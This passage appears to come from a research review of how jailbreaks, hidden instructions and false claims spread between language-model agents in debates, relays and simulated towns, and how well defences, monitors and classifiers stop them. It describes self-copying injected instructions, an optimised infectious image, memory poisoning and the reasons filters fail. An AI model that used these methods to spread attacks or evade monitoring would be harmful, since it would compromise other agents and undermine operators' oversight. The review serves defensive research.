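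The agents' roles may be part of the reason. In Multi-Persona, one agent has the job of disagreeing with another, so if the other refuses a request, it may have to argue against the refusal. This system had the highest score for its worst reply even before any rewriting.

The effect of the template is less specific to debates than its design suggests. It raised the score of the single agent by 1.38 points and the scores of the debates' final answers by between 0.84 and 1.53. Most of its power would thus seem to come from ordinary changes of framing that also work on one model. (The abstract's statement that harmfulness rose from 28.14% to 80.34% is misleading. These are the smallest and largest relative increases in the worst-reply score among the four systems.)

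A separate classifier labeled 70% to 80% of final answers as successful jailbreaks in the most vulnerable settings, and about 30% to 40% on average for GPT-4o and GPT-4. Harmfulness often grew from round to round. In Multi-Persona with GPT-4o, for example, the highest harmfulness score in a round rose from about 2.2 to 3.2. However, some debates ended early, so the later averages include only the debates that continued, which may have involved more troublesome requests.

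These attacks obtained more harmful content, which at best amounts to an on-goal answer. The attacker chose the subject but not the conclusion, and any agent could supply the content. The results show that a single readable message can influence a debate through several rounds, but not that it can make one agent defend a particular claim against objections.

### Debate as a protection

Other agents' objections can also make a harmful agent's replies less harmful. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) paired agents that had harmful, neutral or harmless instructions and let them revise their answers over two rounds. They used 100 opening messages from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive.

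A harmful agent, based on a version of Llama-2 with most of its safety training undone, scored 0.62 at the start. The score fell to 0.53 when the agent reviewed its own answer twice, and to 0.43 when it debated with a harmless Llama-2 agent. When it debated with another harmful agent, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.53, about the same as after self-review. The further drop to 0.43 therefore seems to have come from the harmless partner rather than from debate itself.

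The partner's score worsened from 0.28 to 0.36, so the average for the pair fell only from about 0.45 to 0.39. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the debate made both agents worse. A neutral agent went from 0.20 to 0.67 and its harmful partner from 0.67 to 0.83. Chern and colleagues also tried five-round discussions in which one agent's reply stayed fixed, and most of the change came in the first two rounds.

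These scores measure toxicity, not compliance or control, so they could be low for a polite set of dangerous instructions and high for an insult that gives the attacker nothing useful. No agent had a specific claim to defend, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker could have obtained a chosen verdict. But it shows that instructions to be harmful can lose some of their effect when another agent objects, at least with these early models.

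The apparent conflict with the results of Qi and colleagues is partly due to different starting points. They began with single models that usually refused, and found that debate made the answers worse. The Llama-2 agent started out harmful and debated a safer partner. In both cases the outcome depended on which agent moved further towards the other's position, so adding debate to a system won't reliably protect it unless the safer agents are also less likely to change their positions.

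## Passing an attack from agent to agent

In the M-Spoiler debates, every agent read the request that contained the attacker's suffix. In a relay, one agent reads a document, another summarises what the first one wrote, and a third acts on the summary. The attacker addresses only the first agent, so an instruction meant for the last one has to survive being shortened and reworded.

Suppose a reader agent takes notes on the web page whose hidden line asks models to recommend a brand of tea. An editor agent then condenses the notes, and a writer agent turns them into a newsletter. The wording of the attack survives if the writer receives the hidden line exactly as the attacker typed it. The meaning survives if the writer receives the same request or claim in other words. The effect survives if the newsletter recommends the tea.

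These can happen separately. The notes might report that the page contains a hidden request to promote a tea, which preserves the meaning but would probably make the writer agent less likely to comply. The writer might receive the exact line and not follow it. Or the reader agent might follow the line and write in its notes that the tea is excellent. The writer would then never receive the instruction, but it would receive a false claim that might still get the tea into the newsletter.

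### The cost of each transfer

Losses multiply over transfers as they do over rounds of debate. For an attack with a 95% or a 50% chance of surviving each of five transfers, the chances of reaching the end are

$$0.95^5\approx 77\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^5\approx 3\%.$$

An optimised string depends on its exact tokens, so even a faithful paraphrase will usually destroy it, whereas a readable claim can work in many wordings. Suppose the string steers the first agent 95% of the time but has only a 50% chance of surviving each transfer, while the claim steers an agent 60% of the time and has a 95% chance of surviving each transfer. The string is much better against the first agent, but after five transfers it works about 3% of the time, compared with about 46% for the claim.

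These numbers are invented, and they assume that the agents rewrite what they pass on and that every transfer carries the same risk. If the software forwards messages unchanged, the string arrives intact. Experiments on repeated retelling suggest that the risk varies from one transfer to the next.

### What repeated retelling preserves

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word invented news article about library renovations through 100 chains of 100 calls each to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent, so the model rewrote the message at every step.

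An average of 8.8 of the 26 details that the researchers had marked in the article (34%) survived to the end. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, when a detail had about a 95% chance of surviving each step. If that rate had applied throughout, fewer than 1% of the details would have survived 100 steps. An attack that gets through the first few retellings may therefore last much longer than the early loss rate suggests.

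Some details survived much better than others. The name of the city survived in every chain and the name of the organisation in half of them. Quotations, hedges and percentages each disappeared from half the chains within one to three steps. The text shrank to about 50 words but kept much of its meaning. Its similarity to the original, measured using a language model's numerical representations of the texts, was still about 0.78, where 1 would mean no change.

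Retelling also evened out the tone and reduced emotional language. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara sent ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners through the same kind of chain. The versions ranged from very hesitant to extremely assertive, a spread of 4.8 points on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps the spread was 0.6 points, and all ten versions were moderately confident.

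This complicates the idea that readable attacks survive because they work through meaning. Persuasive adversarial prompts rely on quoted experts, urgency and emotional appeals, which resemble the kinds of material that disappeared early. A later agent might receive the claim without the features that made it persuasive. However, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested retellings of news and opinion, not attacks, so their results don't show how an instruction would fare. They also tracked the details in only one article, and their relay instruction invited the model to leave things out.

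Other instructions can preserve more of a message. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, found that restrictive prompts and less random sampling reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it. Agents can also add to a message when they retell it. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) passed news through agents with assigned personas and graded the distortion for 210 pairings of agent and topic. It graded 47 as "error" (the mildest class), 97 as "lie" and 66 as "propaganda". An attacker who depends on meaning therefore risks an agent either dropping the claim or changing it.

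### An optimised suffix in a simulated town

*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to an optimised string when agents reword it. The simulated town's agents ran on Llama-3-8B and had private memories. They talked in pairs about topics such as which food truck was known for its tacos. One agent asked a question, the other looked up the closest item in its memory and answered in its own words, and the first stored the answer. A single attacker held false answers with a suffix, found by GCG, that made an agent more likely to retrieve them later.

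In a separate test, the team had the model retell the false answers six times. The suffix strongly affected retrieval at the first step, weakly at the second and not at all from the third. The false answers misled agents for longer. Their influence declined, but at the sixth step it was still stronger than that of irrelevant information. The wording therefore lost its effect faster than the meaning, as expected from the trade-off.

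Men and colleagues tested an unreadable suffix and a readable one, and both lost their effect on retrieval in much the same way. The readable suffix presumably lost its effect because it added nothing that an agent would have reason to repeat. Whether text survives a relay seems to depend on whether it makes a point that belongs in the answer, which readable text doesn't always do.

The table shows how often agents chose the attacker's answer after up to 150 rounds of conversation. The figures are averages over towns in which different shares of the agents knew the right answers at the start. In the line and star networks, agents could talk only to their neighbours.

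| Network | No attacker | GCG suffix | Attack that makes agents copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, all connected | 14.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 20 agents, all connected | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 agents, all connected | 13.2% | 32.3% | 85.2% |
| 20 agents in a line | 13.3% | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| 20 agents in a star | 14.4% | 20.0% | 38.9% |

With no attacker present, agents still chose the false answer fairly often because some of them had to guess. The GCG suffix raised that rate by only about 7 percentage points in the line and about 6 in the star.

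The higher rates in the connected towns are weaker evidence of relay than they look, because any agent could meet the attacker directly. Men and colleagues drew new pairs 75 times in 150 rounds, and in each pairing an agent asked its partner one of five questions. In a town of N agents, the chance that a given agent put a given question to the attacker at least once is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5(N-1)}\right)^{75},$$

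or 95% with 6 agents, 55% with 20 and 14% with 100. These estimates follow the measured success rates quite closely, especially if one allows for the wrong answers that agents gave anyway. Most of the GCG suffix's success could have come from agents that heard the false answer from the attacker itself.

The last column shows the results after Men and colleagues optimised a further suffix to make agents repeat the text word for word. Success in the town of 100 rose to 85%, far more than direct contact can explain. They also measured how much of the original wording agents repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over five agent personalities, the overlap was 0.20 when nothing encouraged copying, 0.27 with an ordinary request to copy, and 0.74 with the optimised text.

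This is good evidence for token-level control in a relay, at least with one small model from 2024. The optimised text succeeded by stopping the agents from paraphrasing, so an attacker may be able to prevent the paraphrase that would otherwise destroy a token string. The result doesn't show that such a string can survive being paraphrased.

### An image that the software forwards unchanged

An attack can spread between agents without their help if the system copies it. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied agents that could process text and images, mostly running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. In each round, the software paired the agents. One agent in each pair chose an image from its memory and asked a question about it, and the other answered. The software then saved the same image file in the answering agent's memory. The agents wrote new text in every conversation,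 but the image stayed the same, except in one set of tests with flipping, resizing and compression.

Gu and colleagues optimised an image to make agents choose it from memory and then produce a particular harmful sentence. They put the image in the memory of one agent out of 256. By the 24th round, between 98% and 99% of the agents were producing that exact sentence. In a simulation with a million agents, about one in every thousand started with the image, and nearly all of them were producing the sentence before the 32nd round.

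They describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of infectious disease. Let c_t be the share of agents that carry the image in round t. A carrier that asks a question passes the image on with probability β, and any carrier loses it with probability γ per round, for instance because newer images fill its memory. Half of the agents ask questions in each round, so on average

$$c_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,c_t+\frac{\beta\,c_t(1-c_t)}{2}.$$

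If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it falls to zero. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, 75% of the agents would end up carrying the image.

Another probability, α, is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful sentence. If α were 50% in this example, only 37.5% of the agents would be producing it. In several failed attacks, β stayed high while α dropped. The image continued to spread intact, but agents wrote something merely similar to the target sentence or added irrelevant text, apparently because the conversations had moved away from those the team had used to optimise the image.

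For comparison, Gu and colleagues wrote a readable prompt urging agents to produce and spread harmful content, and gave it to one agent. It infected none of the 256 agents. The prompt failed to jailbreak even the first agent, so the result is not evidence that a prompt loses its meaning when agents pass it on. The comparison also favored the image, because the software forwarded images unchanged while agents reworded all text.

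The team also tried an image containing readable instructions. The software could have forwarded this image unchanged too, but the image infected no agents either. Copying an attack unchanged evidently doesn't spread it unless the content also influences the agent that receives it. However, both readable attacks were written by hand, and the paper describes no search for better ones, while the successful image was optimised over 512 records of earlier conversations.

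### Readable instructions that ask for copying

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that readable instructions can spread between agents, despite the failures in *Agent Smith*. They hid an instruction in a document that the first agent in a chain would process. It told each agent to repeat it to the next, which was meant to keep its wording intact while the agents did their ordinary work. The later agents had roles such as summariser and editor, and all of them ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

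In one arrangement, every agent could read the complete message history, so the instruction didn't have to be passed on. Asking for copies then raised the success rate with GPT-4o by only about 14% for most goals. In the other arrangement, agents saw only part of the history, and success was about 20% lower because a single agent that failed to copy the instruction stopped it from spreading further. A version that didn't ask for copying rarely got past two agents. The trade-off would predict this steep loss for an attack that depends on exact wording, but here the exact wording was ordinary language.

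Copying the instruction is also an extra task for the agents. In some failures, which Lee and Tiwari call "deformed infection", an agent repeated only part of the instruction. GPT-4o did this less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was also more likely to ignore the instruction altogether. For the most complicated goal, which required several agents to cooperate, the copying version of the attack did worse than the plain one in larger groups with a shared history. The researchers suspect that copying interfered with the agents' other tasks.

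They also released the instruction into simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. With an additional manipulation that made agents more likely to recall the instruction, it reached all of them within about 5 turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. In Gu and colleagues' terms, agents lost the instruction faster than they passed it on.

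GPT-4o copied a readable instruction, whereas Men and colleagues found that an ordinary request to copy had little effect on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o was the more capable model and probably followed long instructions more reliably. If that explains the difference, optimised text would help less with copying in stronger models, unless their safety training leads them to ignore instructions to copy. Neither team compared readable and optimised text on a strong model.

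*Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that GCG's average success rate on JailbreakBench was between 0% and 32%, depending on the model, when agents could exchange only limited amounts of text. The agents forwarded the pieces of text word for word, so these low rates don't measure how much rewording weakens an attack.

The other is a small group-chat test by Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. Three agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took turns in a conversation of up to ten messages. One was given a secret and told not to reveal it. In one case, an injected prompt got this agent to reveal the secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

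Qiao and colleagues ran each test only three to five times, so a single case can't establish how often agents would repeat a secret. The agents wrote their own messages, but everyone in the chat could read the original disclosure, and the paper mentions no request to pass it on. The other agents were also told not to ask about the secret. Their silence about it shows that a successful attack on one agent need not spread by itself, but it isn't an example of an instruction failing to pass from one agent to another.

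### False claims in groups of agents

A false claim can spread between agents without an instruction to copy it if they believe it and use it in what they write. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to some of the agents in three-agent debates. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. When only one agent had read the passage, the other two encountered it only through what that agent wrote about the question.

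The false passage had much less effect when only one of the three agents read it. On a set of commonsense questions, giving it to one agent caused 25% to 28% of the drop in accuracy caused by giving it to all three. Correct information kept more of its effect. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. This gap between false and true passages was smaller on factual questions, and one of the three models did not show it there.

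Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of any other dissenting agent. Speaking order mattered more. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

In tests on single agents, rewriting the passage in other styles, such as rumour, propaganda or clickbait, also made little difference. False content relevant to the question misled the agents. This fits the retelling experiments, since an attacker loses little when agents strip out rhetoric that had little effect. But these passages misled agents about facts, and the persuasion experiments on refusals found larger effects from wording. Nobody has tested whether those effects persist when one agent passes the text to another.

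*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar process with newer models and falsehoods introduced on purpose. In the main tests, one agent promoted an invented claim to five others over ten rounds. The agents exchanged messages, kept summaries in private memories and published articles on a simulated web they could all search. They rewrote the messages and memories in every round, but the articles stayed online unchanged.

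The researchers tested 540 claims on ten models. When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds, the average acceptance rate was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. A single agent using ordinary language can evidently get a group of current models to accept a chosen claim, but how often it succeeds depends heavily on the model.

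This is strong evidence of an effect but a weak test of whether meaning survives as agents pass the claim on. The software gave every agent the exact claim to assess in every round and used the same sentence as its search query, so only the arguments for the claim had to survive paraphrase. The comparison with direct questions also favors the attack, because those questions came with no evidence, whereas agents in the network could read articles supporting the claim.

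The shared web probably also explains why the network's shape made so little difference. For most models, acceptance stayed within five percentage points whether the agents could all talk to one another, formed a tree or belonged to two separate communities. In the town that Men and colleagues studied, which had no shared store of information, arranging the agents in a line or star cut the GCG suffix's success from 69% to about 20%.

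In a test with two of the smaller models, Yu and colleagues also removed the dishonest agent after five rounds. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The belief lasted without the dishonest agent, but the remaining agents could still search the articles' exact text, so the experiment can't show whether the belief would have lasted if agents could pass it on only by retelling it.

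## Defences against attacks made of ordinary language

Many jailbreaks, like false claims that spread between agents in ordinary sentences, have nothing odd about their form. Several published defences look for strange characters, fragile wording or a removable suffix, which GCG's strings have but a fluent request may lack. Others try to assess what a request is for or whether the answer would be harmful. These tend to work better against readable prompts, but many also refuse harmless requests.

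### What the defences assume about an attack

In the earlier example, two users want an assistant to reveal the ending of a detective novel. One adds a string of odd symbols, and the other asks for a lecture on the novelist's clues.

A perplexity filter would probably catch the symbols, but the lecture request is ordinary prose.

SmoothLLM copies the prompt several times, changes some characters at random in each copy, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If the changes break the attack with probability α on each of N independent copies, the defence succeeds with probability

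$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is over 99% when α is 80%, but only 0.2% when α is 10%. Voting therefore helps a defence that is already strong but makes a weak one worse. A few typing errors often ruin an optimised string, but the lecture request would still make sense.

Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attack is a suffix within the defence's length limit, one version will be the bare request without the suffix, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches bare requests. Deleting tokens from the end of the lecture request never leaves a bare question about the murderer, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The result depends on whether the filter flags the lecture request itself.

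Conversation monitors add up evidence over several turns. A standard rule called CUSUM keeps a running total,

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i),\qquad G_0=0,$$

where ℓ_i is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than like harmless conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, scores of 1, 1 and 2 would stop it at the third turn, but scores alternating between 0.5 and −0.5 never would. The rule works only if attacks raise the scores on average, and not every harmful conversation does.

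### An audit of six defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested whether these assumptions hold for readable jailbreaks. They also included two defences that rewrite the prompt. Semantic smoothing takes a vote over seven rewordings. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven reconstructions. They ran 100 prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence's failure should look like.

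Attack success rates for the single-message prompts were as follows.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
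| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.5% |

No defence protected both vulnerable models well. Attacks succeeded equally often whether erase-and-check deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as one would expect if the prompts had no removable part. The perplexity detector flagged no prompts at any of five thresholds.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, because attack success rose above the undefended rate in 11 of the 30 pairings of model and defence. The evidence for this is weaker. Success on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter that never fired, and so couldn't have made the model comply. Success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, which is also supposed only to block prompts. Random variation between runs or errors by the judge probably explain much of this. The largest rise, 14 points for SmoothLLM on Phi-4,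 had a p-value of about 0.03, and 30 comparisons would produce about one such result by chance. The drop on Granite under self-denoised smoothing is too large to dismiss in the same way.

The team tested the conversation monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.1% of them, including 75.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message prompt when undefended. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful cases and in 15.1% of the unsuccessful ones. The team counts the alarms in unsuccessful cases as false, but those conversations seem to have been attacks too, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

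An earlier paper reported that this kind of monitor stopped 93% of attacks on a different benchmark. That paper didn't specify how to combine evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied the CUSUM rule. They scored the turns with a keyword search in half of their records and with a language model in the other half, and the published totals combine the two. The poor result may therefore come partly from their version of the monitor.

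The choice of prompts also limits the audit. Most were already public, so developers could have trained models to refuse them. Nobody adapted the prompts to the defences, and attackers who knew which defence they faced might do better. The audit left out safety training and output classifiers, and models run locally lack the checks that a commercial service can add.

### Earlier tests with PAIR and persuasive prompts

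PAIR's designers tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter on models from 2023 and early 2024. They found prompts that worked on undefended models, then sent them again with a defence in place. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. PAIR's prompts were more fragile than one would expect of text that works through its meaning. This gives some support to Pratap and colleagues' decision to group them with GCG's strings.

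Results with the perplexity filter mostly suggest the opposite. With the filter in place, PAIR still succeeded on 81% of behaviours with Vicuna and 40% with GPT-4, while GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%. PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 did fall from 51% to 17%, for no obvious reason. PAIR stops at the first prompt that works, so many of its prompts may only just work. Prompts that spread online have presumably worked for many people, which could explain why SmoothLLM did so little against them in the audit.

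Random character changes had less effect on persuasive adversarial prompts. Three versions of this defence lowered their success by 0 to 18 points on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team that developed the prompts then tried defences aimed at persuasion. The last column below gives GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests the quality of a model's ordinary answers.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Answer quality |
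|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| System prompt to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

A good summary removes the persuasion that a paraphrase can preserve, leaving only the request, which the model is already trained to refuse. The team trained the summariser on plain requests paired with persuasive versions written by the team's own paraphraser. Persuasion written in other ways may therefore succeed more often than the reported 2% to 4%. However, the same summariser also cut PAIR's success rate to 6% or less on all three models, so it works against more than one style.

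Summaries also remove information that should affect the answer. If a teacher asks the homework assistant for quiz answers so they can mark papers, the summary might contain only a request for the answers, and the assistant would refuse. The system prompt keeps that information. It lowered answer quality by only 0.12 points, but GPT-4 still complied with 38% of the requests.

### Judging what a request is for

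A defence called Intention Analysis keeps the full request and has the model work out the request's purpose before answering. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside 15 other defences in a September 2026 review of jailbreak research. They applied PAIR, TAP and seven other attacks to 50 AdvBench requests, and Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, wrote the answers. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which is designed to reveal them. The table shows some of their results.

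| Defence | PAIR success | TAP success | Harmless prompts refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Erase-and-check | 28% | 44% | 46.8% | 19.2 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20% | 26% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| Paraphrase | 2% | 2% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 6% | 6% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Intention Analysis | 4% | 16% | 32.4% | 15.7 s |
| SafeProbing | 8% | 18% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
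| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack, but it did so by refusing every prompt, so it has no practical value as a defence. Intention Analysis added little overhead and cut the attacks' success rate considerably, but it quadrupled the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. Paraphrasing did much better here than in the persuasion tests, but it lowered the combined score for the quality of answers to harmless prompts from 76% to 47%, so some of its protection may come from making all answers worse.

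SafeProbing had the best balance on this model. As the model writes, SafeProbing checks for signs that the model recognises the content as unsafe. This fits Chua and colleagues' conclusion that models recognise harmful content while writing it. But the balance depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-4B, SafeProbing nearly doubled the response time and raised false refusals from 2.4% to 7.6%.

Developers can also train a model to reason about safety before it replies. Mia and colleagues list several such methods, including R2D and ReSA. R2D trains a model on examples of safety reasoning, but its developers tested it mainly on single messages. ReSA has a model draft an answer and check it before replying, which makes it slower on harmless questions. Reasoning can help a model detect flattery or an unlikely story, but it can't establish whether someone asking for quiz answers is really a teacher.

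### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what users send and what the chatbot writes. The developers write a "constitution" that describes permitted and prohibited content, generate examples from it, and train the classifiers on those examples.

Checking the output helps against readable attacks because a story or false credential can make a request look harmless, but detailed instructions for something dangerous are recognisable whatever prompted them. Output checks don't help when the harm depends on who is asking, as with the quiz answers. Anthropic built the classifiers for a few high-risk subjects, such as chemical weapons, where who is asking matters less.

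According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less computing and has two stages. A linear probe, which in effect calculates a weighted sum of numbers inside the model, monitors every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm by the probe therefore uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal unless the larger classifier also flags the exchange. If that classifier used half as much computing per exchange as the chatbot and checked 2% of exchanges, it would add 1% to the total computing.

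The finished system had a compute overhead of 3.5% relative to the previous generation, compared with 150% for a single classifier that assessed every exchange. If these percentages are shares of the previous generation's 23.7% overhead, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Testers also found high-risk vulnerabilities at a rate 43% lower than with the single classifier.

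The new system refused 0.05% of production queries, and some of those refusals may have been correct. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points, which was an increase over the model's existing refusals and counted conversations instead of queries.

These figures come from a system built for production, but none of them measures how often PAIR, TAP or persuasive adversarial prompts succeed. Mia and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP in 2026, but on a much smaller model. The closest results for larger models come from Wang, Sycara and Xie, whose false-purpose attack succeeded on about 60% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Success rates from small open models therefore don't reliably show how well current frontier services resist these attacks.

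### Safe answers from compromised agents

An agent can make plans, store notes and use tools before it writes its final answer. Mia and colleagues examined these steps separately, using harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. The TRACE attack mainly targets an agent's planning, while MINJA plants entries in its memory. In the Self-Eval defence, a model checks for harm.

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory |
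|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | – |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | – |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% | – |
| MINJA | 17.3% | – | 93.2% |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | – | 95.7% |

Nearly all the plans were unsafe with both TRACE and Self-Eval. Judged by the final answers alone, TRACE seemed to have failed and Self-Eval seemed to have solved the problem. With MINJA, the agent retrieved the planted entries every time with every defence.

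A planted entry can do harm later. Suppose someone gets the homework assistant to store a note that a pupil is a teacher. A check might block the pupil's request for quiz answers today, but the note would still be there when the pupil asks again tomorrow.

The results for tools are less informative. The judge classed 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions as unsafe without an attack and 68% under TRACE. The rate without an attack was probably high because the tasks themselves were harmful. The percentages for final answers are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the drop from 13.5% to 11.5% is a difference of one task. The rise in unsafe planning is much too large to be explained by a change in one task.

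Some defences limit what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise a bad request. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A persuasive message may change what the model tries to do, but it can't change a fixed rule. Such rules don't stop the agent from writing harmful text, and they fail if someone approves too broad a permission. CaMeL keeps untrusted data from changing the course of a program, but it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. It is therefore better suited to prompt injections hidden in documents than to jailbreaks typed by the user.

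### Containing the spread between agents

The infectious image in *Agent Smith* would have died out if agents had lost it quickly enough. A defence can therefore work by helping agents find and delete it.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, designed a defence that does this. Each agent simulates future conversations using several invented personas. In a healthy agent, different personas should choose different images and write different replies. An infected agent tends to choose the same image whatever the persona. The defence measures the variety of images by their entropy,

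$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where p_i is the share of choices that went to image i. Eight personas that chose eight different images would give an entropy of 3 bits, and eight that chose the same image would give 0. If both the entropy and the variety of the replies fall below thresholds taken from healthy systems, the defence treats the agent as infected. It undoes recent changes to the agent's image collection if its behaviour has just shifted. Otherwise it repeatedly splits the collection and tests the parts until it finds the harmful image.

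Ma and colleagues report that this defence reduced the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%. Earlier defences spread a second image to displace the first, but even when this worked, it made the agents' conversations more alike.

The method may not transfer well to false claims in ordinary language. A claim can affect many different conversations without making them look the same. Agents also become more alike when they learn something true, such as that 43 tulips are left, so a drop in variety wouldn't show whether they had been misled or had corrected a mistake.

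### Whether weak control helps the defender

Readable attacks often get a model to answer without giving the attacker a correct answer. In the jailbreak tax experiments, PAIR left one model solving only about 8% of school mathematics problems. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of being right, an attacker who could recognise a right answer would find at least one in 20 attempts with a probability of

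$$1-0.92^{20}\approx 81\%.$$

An attacker who couldn't check the answers would be wrong 92% of the time. Low accuracy therefore protects mainly against people who can't test what they receive. This protection is also unreliable because Zhu and colleagues found that strong models lost little accuracy under most readable jailbreaks.

A defender can give suspected attackers vague or misleading replies instead of refusing. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with four cooperating agents. In 100 multi-turn attacks on each of four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, average attack success was between 6% and 14%. Judging models rated 53% to 67% of the outcomes as misleading. The headline figure, a 68.77% reduction in attack success, seems to be relative to the average of four other defences. Relative to the best of them on each model, the reduction was between 37% and 64%.

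Misleading replies could be especially effective against automated attacks. If PAIR's judge scored a decoy as a successful jailbreak, the search would end with a useless answer, much as a poor evaluator ended TAP's searches too early. But Li and colleagues used models to judge whether replies were misleading, which doesn't show that a human attacker would believe them. The method could also harm honest users more than a refusal would. For example, a teacher given false quiz answers may mark the whole class wrongly instead of looking the answers up elsewhere.

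Imprecise output can also do damage directly. An insult can hurt without being accurate, and wrong instructions for handling a dangerous substance could injure the person who follows them or someone nearby. In group decisions, an attacker may only need to prevent the right result, and M-Spoiler did this much more often than it produced the verdict the attacker chose.
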